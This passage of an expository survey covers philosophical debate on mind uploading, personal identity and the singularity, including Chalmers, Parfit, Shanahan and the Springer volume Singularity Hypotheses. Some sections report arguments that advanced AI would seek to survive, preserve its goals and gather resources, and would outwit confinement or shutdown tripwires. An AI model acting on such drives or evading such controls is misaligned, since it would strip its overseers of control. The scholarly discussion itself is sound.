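He also argued that the upload's experiences would be of the same kind as the original's. He called consciousness an organisational invariant, meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same conscious states. The common remark that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet does not settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious, because wetness depends on what something is made of and consciousness may not. Being a computer does not, so a simulated computer really is a computer. If consciousness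 is like being a computer in this respect, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain is conscious.

### Kurzweil, Dennett and Brown on consciousness

Many readers were surprised that Chalmers thought machines could be conscious, since his work on the hard problem might seem to suggest that they could not. In a famous example, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room might know everything about how the brain responds to red and still not know what it is like to see red. Chalmers calls this the epistemic gap, meaning a limit on what one can know from the physical facts alone.

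According to Chalmers, Kurzweil largely agreed with him, accepting that there is such a gap, that believing in another being's consciousness takes a "leap of faith", and that machines that seem conscious almost certainly will be. Chalmers found the agreement useful because it suggested that his combination of views was not just a personal quirk.

In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) read the 2010 paper as a detective story whose real subject was Chalmers's view of consciousness. Dennett thinks there is no epistemic gap, and that once we have explained everything the brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. He liked the gradual-replacement argument and wondered why it had not persuaded Chalmers to agree with him. If it is absurd to suppose that a person could lose consciousness while functioning exactly as before, consciousness seems to be little more than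 that functioning.

Chalmers gave two answers. First, fading consciousness would be strange but is logically possible, and a logical possibility is enough for a gap. Second, the argument only compares brains with their artificial copies, and shows that if one is conscious, so is the other. Either both have an equally wide gap between their physical workings and their consciousness, or neither has one.

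This second answer seems right. Dennett can hold that no gap exists, but he needs a separate argument for it. He also offered seven psychological explanations of why Chalmers resists his view, under headings such as faith and fame. Chalmers replied that a great many people, including Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker, share his reasons, and that Dennett's explanations could not apply to all of them.

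Brown's objection concerned philosophical zombies, beings physically identical to people but without any experience. Chalmers thinks we can coherently conceive of zombies and uses them to argue against materialism, the view that everything is physical. According to Chalmers, Brown argued that a materialist who thinks consciousness is biological can accept zombies too. Suppose somebody perfectly simulates our whole world, including its physics. On the biological view, the simulated people are not conscious. But they have the same physical structure as we do and live in a world with the same physics, so Brown concluded that they are zombies.

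Chalmers replied that a perfect simulation of a brain is not a physical duplicate of it, because it consists of processes in silicon and has no neurons. It duplicates only the brain's organisation, and everybody already agrees that a biological theorist can deny that such a thing is conscious. The simulated people would describe their brains just as we describe ours, but he did not think this makes the two kinds of brain physically the same. He compared the case to a thought experiment about a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition, and so is not water.

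### Would it be you?

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers illustrated this with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has exactly the same kind of experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So having the same organisation as the original is not enough to make an upload that person.

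Chalmers's discussion owes a lot to Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* dealt with a similar case, teletransportation. A machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. Biological theories of survival require a living brain or organism to continue, so they imply that you die. Psychological theories require continuity of memories and other mental states, so they tend to imply that you survive. Others think that whether you survive is a further fact, which you could not work out even from all the physical and mental facts.

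Chalmers reported professional philosophers' views from the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which had 931 respondents. The survey did not ask about uploading, so its question about teletransportation is the closest comparison.

| View of survival | Share who accepted it or leaned towards it | Of these, teletransportation is survival | Of these, teletransportation is death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
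| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | | 38% | 31% |

Philosophers were almost evenly divided on whether a person survives teletransportation, and nearly a third chose neither answer. Fewer would probably have said that a person survives uploading, because a teletransported person still has a human brain.

Chalmers was unsure whether a person would survive being uploaded, and he gave an argument on each side. In the pessimistic one, a machine scans a man named Dave and uploads him without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is still Dave, with a claim to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy when Dave's brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

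An optimist can reply that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, which is BioDave if he exists and otherwise DigiDave. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether another being exists, which many people find hard to accept. An optimist can also reply that DigiDave is Dave whether or not BioDave exists. But then DigiDave and BioDave would apparently have to be the same person, although they may be thinking quite different things.

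Chalmers thought the optimist's best reply was to treat the case as fission, in which one person splits in two. Parfit had discussed a case in which surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body. He suggested that the original person is not identical to either of the resulting people but survives as both, and that survival is what matters. On this view Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, although it is unclear which of them should get the house.

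The optimistic argument again uses gradual uploading. Suppose that engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months. After one month he is surely still Dave, and it seems that no later replacement could turn him into somebody else. So he is still Dave at the end, when his brain is fully artificial. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the 1% replacements kills him, or that he dies gradually. But our brains also replace their matter over the years, and few people think that this is slowly killing us.

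Chalmers then imagined speeding up the process. If Dave survives when it takes years, he should survive when it takes hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds would be different. The limit is instant uploading, where the computer replaces the whole brain at once. If Dave survives that, destroying his brain and starting the upload is no worse than replacing the brain gradually.

The two arguments can't both be sound, since one implies that Dave survives destructive uploading and the other implies that he doesn't. Chalmers thought the pessimist's best reply to the argument from gradual uploading is that the intermediate stages matter, just as replacing a ship's planks one at a time preserves the ship but building a replica from scratch creates a new one. His instincts favoured optimism, but he said he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. He was reasonably confident that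 gradual uploading is a form of survival, and he would happily choose it over staying in an ever slower biological body.

### Objections about survival

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive uploading. According to Chalmers, they argued that destructive uploading might move a person from Australia to the United States in an instant, without the person passing through any place in between, and that objects do not behave like that. Chalmers answered that a university is an object of a sort. Yale moved to New Haven early in its history, and one can easily imagine that an official decree moved it there in an instant.

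The Yale example shows that some objects can jump, but universities are unusual. They exist partly because people agree that they do, so people can move them by agreement. Trees and rivers cannot jump, and a person is not obviously more like a university than like a tree. But Corabi and Schneider would need to show that a person is like a tree in the relevant respects, and that looks very close to assuming a biological view of survival from the start.

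They also objected to gradual uploading, arguing that there is a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into existence. Chalmers thought they had misunderstood the process. In the version he had in mind, the system goes from fully biological to 99% biological, then 98%, and so on, and the person is there throughout. If the person changes location at all, they do so one neuron at a time.

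Corabi and Schneider also argued that if gradual uploading preserved a person's stream of consciousness, engineers could upload the same person to two places at once, and the stream would continue in both. Chalmers doubted that this would be easy, because the artificial parts must work with the remaining brain at each stage, and it is hard to see how two separate sets could both do so. If it did happen, he replied, it would be another case of fission, and uploading would add no new difficulty.

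The philosopher Barry Dainton agreed that gradual uploading preserves the person but thought destructive uploading does not. He held that survival depends on a continuous stream of consciousness, or the capacity for one. This gives a principled reason to resist arguing from gradual to instant uploading. In a gradual upload, most of the old brain is still running as each new part joins in, whereas in an instant one nothing carries the stream across. Chalmers had admitted that continuity becomes less secure as the replaced chunks get larger.

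A view like Dainton's has to deal with dreamless sleep, which interrupts the stream of consciousness. Dainton's solution was that you are the same person in the morning if your experiences before and after sleep would have belonged to a single stream had you been conscious all night. Chalmers was not sure that this works, because one could consistently think that you would have remained the same person if you had stayed awake, but that falling asleep ended one person's life and began another's. He claimed only that Dainton's condition seems not to rule this out.

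Dainton's main criticism was that Chalmers could not treat continuity as the best guide to survival and also take seriously two other views he had discussed. One is that survival is a further fact. The other, the deflationary view, is that there is no deep fact about survival, only various biological, causal and psychological relations between us and later beings. Dainton argued that if continuity guarantees survival, nothing further is left to know, and survival is as real as anyone could want. Chalmers replied that the best available guide can still be fallible, since a single stream of consciousness could perhaps belong to one self at the beginning and another at the end.

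Chalmers was somewhat more sympathetic to the deflationary view. He thought we ordinarily imagine a deep kind of survival, which he called Edenic, after the Garden of Eden. If there is no such thing, then we do not survive a night's sleep in that sense either, and destructive uploading is not much worse than falling asleep. The remaining question is which future beings we have reason to care about.

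As Chalmers describes her commentary, the psychologist Susan Blackmore held that special concern for one's own future self has no rational basis, although there may be other reasons to care about that person, for example because she will carry on one's projects. Chalmers thought this was the most consistent form of the deflationary view. He disliked Parfit's more moderate position, that some relations to future people give us reason to care about them in the way we normally care about ourselves. He thought those relations seemed important only because we took them as signs of a deeper survival, and that they have little force without it. But he said he found it impossible to give up concern for his own future.

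If Blackmore is right, nobody can be mistaken about whether they will survive uploading. On this view, someone who cares about their upload as they care about the person they will be tomorrow loses nothing important by uploading. That makes the choice less frightening, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know whether they care.

Chalmers (2014) republished the uploading part of the paper as a chapter in *Mind Uploading*, without the discussion of further facts and deflation. The chapter therefore includes the two opposing arguments but not the idea that might explain why neither is decisive. If there is no deep fact about survival, one would more or less expect strong arguments for opposite conclusions.

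Chalmers considered freezing the brains of people who die before uploading is possible, or hoping that a superintelligence will one day reconstruct them from recordings, writings and medical scans. He was not sure that such a reconstruction would count as survival. He said his own strategy was to write about the singularity, in the hope that our successors would reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

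### How a superintelligence might see these questions

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) suggested that a machine more intelligent than us might stop caring about such questions. His paper *Satori Before Singularity* (*satori* is the Zen Buddhist word for awakening) considers only minds that are better than ours in kind, which excludes a human-level AI that is made faster or larger, or copied many times.

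Shanahan described several stages that a mind might go through:

- A **non-reflective** creature, such as a human infant, cannot distinguish how things seem from how they are.
- A **pre-reflective** creature can, so it can form hypotheses and discover that it was wrong.
- A **reflective** creature goes on to wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything it experiences might be an illusion. It ends up certain only of its own thinking, and it then has to explain how this inner self relates to the outer world.
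- A **post-reflective** creature has been through all this and no longer feels any pull towards such questions.

Shanahan thought most human philosophers are stuck at the reflective stage. They feel there must be a fact about what consciousness is, or about whether a person survives uploading, but no experiment could reveal it. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and on Buddhist texts, which he thought were meant to free people from these questions rather than answer them. Few people, if any, have managed to live free of them. He blamed evolution, which built our brains to protect a single lasting self.

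An AI need not have this heritage. Shanahan borrowed an idea from the philosopher John Campbell, who imagined intelligent creatures that often split in two and merge, inheriting one another's memories. Shanahan pointed out that constant splitting would make it impossible to finish a train of thought, so he allowed them stable periods in between. Such creatures could do science and wonder whether the world is an illusion. But they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self, and they might conclude only that there is thought, not, as Descartes did, "I think". Copying and merging memories is much easier in a computer than in a brain, so AIs could live like this, and the question of whether Dave survives uploading would hardly arise for them.

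Shanahan thought this might also prevent superintelligence, because a post-reflective AI would have no obvious wish to reproduce or improve itself. Progress might then stop at the first machines that surpass us, which would be a motivational defeater. He acknowledged that a machine might become superintelligent before it became post-reflective, and said he was not making a prediction.

Shanahan's view is closer to Kant's than to Hume's, because he thought a sufficiently advanced mind would tend to have certain motives and lack others. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, and Shanahan accepted that powerful machines might be stuck at an earlier stage. But he argued that any mind capable of open-ended creativity must coordinate a vast number of processes into a unified whole. Such a mind could suffer, and if it understood the post-reflective condition,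 it would want to reach it to escape suffering. Each step of this argument is doubtful, and Shanahan presented the claims about unity and creativity only as plausible. A machine without any sense of self might also want to create a better successor for some other reason, such as curing diseases. As Blackmore pointed out, one can care about a project without caring who completes it.

Chalmers noticed that Shanahan's superintelligent beings hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself likes best. By the same reasoning, he joked, superintelligent machines will certainly be dualists. He thought they would more likely have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated, and that this may be our best hope of progress on problems such as consciousness.

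## The Springer volume Singularity Hypotheses

While the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* was gathering replies to Chalmers, four academics were preparing a book on the singularity for Springer. They were Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, and the philosophers James Moor of Dartmouth College, Johnny Søraker of the University of Twente and Eric Steinhart of William Paterson University. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) covered more topics than Chalmers had. It included Kurzweil's trends, human enhancement, and a part for people who think the idea is wrong.

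### How the editors put the book together

The volume began with an open call for essays, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, in which Eden, Søraker and Moor asked for abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words by 15 January 2011 and essays of about 7,000 words by the end of that September. They complained that much of what people hear about the singularity comes from fiction and "apocalyptic propaganda", and asked for essays that a scientifically literate non-specialist could follow. Somebody reposted the call on LessWrong as *singularity nonfiction compilation to be written*. The editors later wrote in *About the Volume* that they had invited people already working on these questions, and that the essays and commentaries were peer-reviewed. Both accounts can be true, since editors often advertise and also invite people, but it is unclear which authors answered the call and which were invited.

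Several chapters were public before the book came out. Loosemore (2011) put *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the chapter he wrote with Ben Goertzel, online in March 2011. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute posted his chapter on a web forum, as *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, and asked readers for comments while it was under review. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) wrote that chapter's original abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, but Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote the finished chapter, which cites Bostrom's work and acknowledges his comments.

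The editors settled the contents of *Singularity Hypotheses* in June 2012, and the book carries a 2012 copyright date, but according to Springer's page, the e-book came out on 3 April 2013 and the hardback on 13 April. Citations therefore differ on the year. For example, the University of Essex has two records of the editors' introduction, one dated 2012 and one dated 2013.

After the introduction, the volume has 19 chapters in four parts. Critical commentaries, most of them a page or two long, follow 17 of the chapters.

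| Part | Chapter | Commentary by |
|---|---|---|
| I. A singularity of artificial superintelligence | Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" | Robin Hanson |
| | Itamar Arel, "The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence" | William Rapaport |
| | Jürgen Schmidhuber, "New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History" | Aaron Sloman; Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello |
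| | Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" | Peter Bishop |
| II. Concerns about artificial superintelligence | Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" | Jordi Vallverdú |
| | Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model" | None |
| | James Miller, "Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity" | Robin Hanson |
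| | Steve Omohundro, "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good" | Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach |
| | Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" | Colin Allen |
| III. A singularity of posthuman superintelligence | David Pearce, "The Biointelligence Explosion" | Illah Nourbakhsh |
| | Randal Koene, "Embracing Competitive Balance" | Philip Rubin |
| | Dennis Bray, "Brain Versus Machine" | Randal Koene |
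| | David Roden, "The Disconnection Thesis" | None |
| IV. Skepticism | Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, interim report of the AAAI panel | Itamar Arel; Vernor Vinge |
| | Theodore Modis, "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" | Vernor Vinge; Ray Kurzweil |
| | Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, "The Slowdown Hypothesis" | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| | Diane Proudfoot, "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" | Francis Heylighen |
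| | Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" | Vernor Vinge; Michael Anissimov |
| | Eric Chaisson, "A Singular Universe of Many Singularities" | Theodore Modis |

The pairing usually sets a sceptic against an enthusiast, in either order. Unlike Chalmers, who replied to every critic in the journal symposium, the chapter authors don't get to answer their commentators. At least seven contributors wrote for both publications: Schmidhuber, Goertzel, Selmer Bringsjord, Yampolskiy, Hanson, Heylighen and Kurzweil.

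### What counts as a singularity hypothesis

Eden, Steinhart and Moor wrote the introduction with David Pearce, who also contributed a chapter. They thought scientists could not study the singularity until someone restated it as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", so they sent the contributors fifteen questions. They asked what the hypothesis claims and what could refute it, which quantities are supposedly accelerating, what conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion, and whether Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of components on a chip) has the same status as the laws of thermodynamics.

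They then distinguished two scenarios that share the name. The first is Good's intelligence explosion, in which the successive generations are software minds. In the second, which the editors called a "biointelligence explosion", people amplify their own abilities until a posthuman race emerges that has overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human mind.

Whole brain emulation fits badly into this division. The editors put uploads with the posthumans, and Koene's chapter on emulation is in Part III. But an emulation is also a software mind that someone can copy, speed up and edit, and Muehlhauser and Salamon count it as AI in Part I. Chalmers also put emulation on both sides, as his main route to AI and as his way for people to keep up with it. The division works for pure cases, such as a machine designed from scratch or a genetically enhanced person.

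The editors counted a manuscript as being about a singularity only if it had two features, acceleration and discontinuity. Acceleration means increasingly fast growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar, economic output, or the number of major milestones per century. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, whether it takes a few hours or some years. They thought the word "singularity" owed less to mathematics than to black holes, where quantities such as density stop being meaningful and an event horizon hides what happens inside. By analogy, IQ scores might stop meaning anything for superintelligent minds, and people might be unable to predict what such minds would do.

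These two features are less closely connected than the introduction suggests. Exponential growth accelerates for ever but has no breaking point, so a quantity that doubles every two years is finite in every future year. A mathematical discontinuity requires faster-than-exponential growth, as in Solomonoff's equation with its squared term. Chalmers's argument also falls short of the editors' definition, because a chain of machines, each 10% better than the last, would eventually reach superintelligence without any break in the curve. To meet the definition, a reader would have to add a claim about how people experience the change or how suddenly it comes.

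In the introduction, the editors credit the mathematician John von Neumann with using "singularity" in its modern sense well before Vinge, citing a 1958 tribute by Stanislaw Ulam. They see a distant precursor of the idea in the philosopher Hegel, who in 1807 described human culture rising towards absolute knowledge, and a nearer one in the American writer Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed a law of acceleration that measured technological progress by how much coal society burned, and he later calculated that history would reach its limit by about 2025. The editors call this date "remarkably close" to modern forecasts, but the match could equally be a warning about curve-fitting, since his measure was coal use.

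The editors also set out what they called the Argument from Acceleration, which they took to be the main case that advocates make:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to think it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, our achievements will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So this transformation is likely.

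This is Kurzweil's argument. Chalmers did not rely on any trend continuing, and distrusted forecasts that did. Much of the sceptical part of the book objects to steps 2 and 3 of the Argument from Acceleration, and those objections could succeed completely without affecting Chalmers's three premises.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for an explosion

The book's most systematic defence of the intelligence explosion hypothesis is *Intelligence Explosion*, by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) of the Singularity Institute. They argued that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit us enormously.

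They began by dropping many assumptions that people associate with the singularity, including that Moore's law will continue, that progress is exponential, that faster computers think faster, and even that AI research will speed up. They also avoided telling a detailed story about the future, because each added step makes a story less probable. They argued that many different paths lead to an intelligence explosion, as with the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, and cited psychological research suggesting that people underestimate the likelihood of such outcomes.

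They defined intelligence as the power to achieve one's goals across many domains, divided by the resources used. If two machines achieve their goals equally well and one needs half the computing time, that one is more intelligent. As they acknowledged in a footnote, the definition has the odd consequence that giving a machine more hardware makes it more powerful but not more intelligent. If a human-level AI took over every computer on Earth and became a thousand times as capable by using a thousand times the resources, its intelligence would not have changed. Their "intelligence explosion" is about capability, and they described it as a process that leads to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole.

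#### When AI might arrive

Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed methods for predicting when human-level AI will arrive and found none reliable. Experts do little better than laypeople at long-range forecasting. Extrapolating from past progress is also risky. For example, someone who watched an infant's progress in calculus might predict that the child will master it in the year 3000. They thought it might help to measure progress per unit of effort instead of per year. A man who digs 100 metres of a 10-kilometre ditch in a day would need 100 days at that rate, but the ditch would be finished sooner if twenty people with mechanical diggers joined him.

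One of their methods uses only the fact that AI research had gone on for 56 years, since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, without producing human-level AI. It treats the arrival of AI as if it were decided by tossing a coin once a year, with the coin's bias unknown.

- If the chance were 90% a year, the probability of 56 years without AI would be 0.1⁵⁶, or one in 10⁵⁶.
- If it were 10% a year, the probability would be 0.9⁵⁶, about 0.3%.
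- If it were 1% a year, the probability would be 0.99⁵⁶, about 57%.
- If it were one in a million, the probability would be almost 100%.

The long wait is therefore strong evidence against AI arriving next year, but it is little help in deciding between a wait of 200 years and a wait of two million. The model is deliberately crude. Its main weakness is that it assumes the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, which nobody who thinks research makes progress believes.

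They then listed what might slow or speed up research. The obstacles included the end of Moore's law, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and a decision not to build AI. The accelerators included better hardware, economic rewards, a race to be first, and better algorithms. As an example of better algorithms, IBM's Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions a second to play chess at Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, while another program needed only a hundredth of that in 2003. They also pointed out that the greatest advances in speech recognition and translation had come from very large collections of data, not from cleverer hand-written programs.

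Like Schmidhuber, they thought philosophers had overlooked two theoretical breakthroughs, Schmidhuber's Gödel machines and Hutter's ideal agent AIXI. Programmers had already built a rough approximation to AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and the arcade game Pac-Man from scratch. In hindsight the remark about data looks like the better guide, because today's leading systems are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text.

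They concluded that it would be misguided to be 90% confident that AI will arrive this century, and also wrong to be 90% confident that it won't. Chalmers's credence of over one half falls between those limits. They called their claim reasonable but "not scientific", because technological forecasting isn't advanced enough to support a scientific one. The editors had asked for a falsifiable conjecture, and the book's leading advocates of an intelligence explosion acknowledged that they could not provide one on timing.

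#### From human level to superintelligence

To support their second claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon compared brains with computers. A skull limits a brain to about 100 billion neurons, but a machine could fill a warehouse. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 75 metres a second or less, and neurons fire so slowly that a brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence. An AI is also easy to copy. When a person learns a job, only that person improves, but if an AI becomes 10% better at earning money, copies of it can replace every other AI on the available hardware. Copies with the same goals would cooperate without the usual conflicts, and engineers could edit them in ways that nobody can edit a human brain.

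Muehlhauser and Salamon also argued that machines would have reason to improve themselves. Following Omohundro and Bostrom, they held that almost any final goal gives an intelligent machine the same four intermediate goals: to survive, to keep its final goals unchanged, to become more rational and intelligent, and to acquire resources. Each of these helps it get whatever it ultimately wants. This bears on the motivational defeaters that Chalmers thought most likely. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, a machine will usually want to improve, and its makers would have to make a special effort to stop it.

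But two of these goals can conflict. A machine that wants to keep its final goals unchanged has a reason not to build a more intelligent successor until it is sure the successor will share them. Muehlhauser and Salamon stressed elsewhere in the chapter how hard it is for people to give a machine the right goals. A machine might find this hard too, and its wish to preserve its goals could then delay an explosion until the problem was solved.

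They said little about the loop itself because Chalmers had discussed it in detail, and added only a few remarks. The most useful came from Hanson. If machines do some share of the work of designing AI almost instantly and people do the rest at the usual speed, the time a design takes depends on the share left to people. Raising the machines' share from 50% to 51% cuts the time from 50% of its original length to 49%, which hardly matters. Raising it from 98% to 99% cuts the time from 2% to 1%, which doubles the speed. Going from 99% to 100% removes the human bottleneck. So progress could look slow for a long time and then become very fast, even if the machines' share rose only in small steps.

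This explains why an explosion might be sudden, but it doesn't show that there will be one. Once people drop out of the process, what happens depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which is the proportionality thesis again. Their own list of obstacles includes the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and they cited research showing that in some fields each discovery takes more effort than the one before. They counted this only as a possible delay to the first human-level AI, but it would apply just as well afterwards to machines looking for the next improvement.

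The comparison of brains with computers is the stronger part of their case because it doesn't depend on machines designing better machines. If engineers could build one machine with human abilities, they could run it faster and make thousands of copies, and the result might be far more capable than any group of people. Chalmers had a similar fallback argument, based on speed. This kind of argument supports vast capability better than it supports an intelligence explosion.

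#### Controlling it

Muehlhauser and Salamon sided with Hume on values, without Chalmers's hesitation, and held that a machine with any degree of intelligence can pursue any goal. They concluded that a superintelligence would destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing something else, unless its makers specifically designed it not to. They argued that confining such a machine, or fitting it with tripwires that shut it down, would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. Limiting it to answering questions might only delay the danger, because other teams would soon build less restricted machines.

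Their preferred solution was what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a machine with stable goals that are good for humanity. Since nobody knows how to build one, they recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means putting work that reduces the risk ahead of work that increases it, so that research on making AI safe stays ahead of research on making it powerful. That advice is sensible even if an explosion is unlikely, because it would also help with machines that improve slowly.

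### Hanson's commentary

In the two pages that follow the chapter, Hanson extended the comparison with conflicts between generations that he had made in the symposium. He quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning about powerful machines and replaced the words for machines with "descendants". The passage still made sense, and he took that to show that AI has little to do with the problem. He argued that conflicts between generations get worse over time because humanity's total power has grown at an increasing rate, and values change faster when power grows faster.

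Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, but Muehlhauser and Salamon want a guarantee. Hanson compared them to political totalitarians, who will sacrifice economic growth to keep control of society. A "value totalitarian" would hold back the growth of human capacity until they were sure they could control what future beings want. Hanson doubted that this is possible. AI with a transparent design would have to be among the first efficient kinds of AI, and either every team would have to agree on good values or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He was wary of the concentration of power such an attempt would require, though he admitted that the option deserves consideration.

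Muehlhauser and Salamon had anticipated the comparison in a footnote answering Hanson's symposium paper. They wrote that past changes of power replaced particular groups, but this one might end the whole human species. That is a real difference in the stakes, but it doesn't answer Hanson's worry about power. Their chapter gives him some support, because they wrote that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one, which would require more control over the world than any government has ever had.

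Hanson's comparison with brainwashing children is less convincing. A child already has a mind of its own, which indoctrination overrides, but a machine has no values until somebody or something gives it some. Leaving those values to chance or market competition would also be a way of choosing them.

### Posthumans

Contributors to Part III disagree about how much of humanity would survive a posthuman singularity. Pearce expected people to rewrite their own genetic code and eventually to abolish suffering throughout the living world. Koene thought that emulated minds might develop values that humans find alien, but hoped that their origin in human brains would preserve some human values. Bray, who examined the biochemistry of the brain, cautioned that a working emulation may require much more than a model of neurons and their connections. His caution also applies to Chalmers's case for premise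 1, which had come to rest mainly on emulation.

Roden's chapter is the most purely philosophical of the four. He called the point at which posthumans break away from humanity "disconnection", and argued that nobody can know beforehand what they will be like, because some properties of a process appear only when it runs, and people can predict them only after seeing them happen once. For example, nobody at the time could have foreseen how the work of the nineteenth-century logicians Frege and Boole, which underlies modern programming languages, would affect the world. But Roden did not think posthumans would be permanently beyond our understanding. We might come to understand them later, especially if intermediate beings could interpret for both sides.

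Roden concluded from this that we have a reason to help create posthumans or to become posthuman ourselves, because we want to be able to judge whether they would be good or bad, and we can do this properly only after some exist. One objection is the precautionary principle, that anyone who wants to do something potentially disastrous has to show that it is safe. Roden replied that the strictest version of this principle forbids almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A milder version applies only when there is some evidence of harm, and he argued that there will be none until a disconnection is close.

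Roden is right that the strictest version defeats itself. But if the evidence will come only at the last moment, that seems a better reason to approach it slowly than to hurry towards it. Chalmers also accepts that the effects are unpredictable, but he draws the opposite lesson and advises creating one generation at a time and studying it in a virtual world.

### The AAAI panel

The sceptical part opens with a report older than Chalmers's paper, the interim report of a panel of leading AI researchers on the long-term effects of their work. The panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Bart Selman of Cornell University, wrote it. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, organised the panel in 2008 and 2009. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met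 in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group of panellists recommended telling the public that such radical outcomes are unlikely. The chairs gave neither a probability nor the reasons for the skepticism, so it is impossible to tell whether the panel doubted that human-level AI would come soon, that it would lead to anything greater, or both.

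The panel's recommendations were more open-minded than its verdict. Members wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely different versions of it are. The panel worried about nearer-term problems too. Criminals and hostile governments might use AI to learn about individuals over long periods and then secretly act against them. Someone would have to decide who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and nobody knew how people would respond to machines that express feelings they don't have.

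The verdict deserves some weight as evidence about the singularity, because the panellists knew the technology better than almost anyone. But it is the opinion of one small group that the association's president chose, and it is dated. The chairs contrasted AI with the fast-moving biology of 1975 and noted that researchers openly found the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing", which few people would say of AI now.

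### Curves that level off

In a chapter aimed mainly at Kurzweil, the physicist-turned-futurist Theodore Modis argued that technological change follows S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off. An S-curve looks exponential only for a short time, so people who extrapolate from that stretch will predict an explosion that never happens.

The mistake is easy to make. Suppose a technology is at 1% of its eventual limit and is doubling about every two years. The table compares an exponential curve with the standard S-curve (the logistic function) from that starting point.

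| Years | Exponential, as % of the limit | S-curve, as % of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 12 | 64 | 39 |
| 16 | 256 | 72 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 91 |

With slightly noisy data, the curves would be hard to tell apart for the first eight years. Twelve years later, one is more than eleven times as high as the other.

This is a strong objection to step 2 of the Argument from Acceleration, but the early part of an S-curve doesn't show where the limit is. To show that there will be no singularity, Modis needs a reason to think that computing and related technologies will level off before they lead to machines much more intelligent than people. If the limit is far above the human level, the curve will reach superintelligence before it flattens. Muehlhauser and Salamon, who explicitly said they did not assume exponential trends, can accept S-curves without changing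 their argument. Chalmers can too, because he needed only enough steps to reach AI++.

Vinge and Kurzweil replied to Modis in print, and Kurzweil's reply is among the longest commentaries in the book. In excerpts from a draft review, Harold Linstone, editor-in-chief of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, called Modis's essay excellent and said that the exchange with Kurzweil showed the value of the format.

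Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti went further than Modis. Their "slowdown hypothesis" is that the pace of change is not accelerating and has even begun to decline. If they are right, Kurzweil's argument fails at its first step, because there is no recent acceleration to extrapolate. Yudkowsky wrote the commentary on their chapter.

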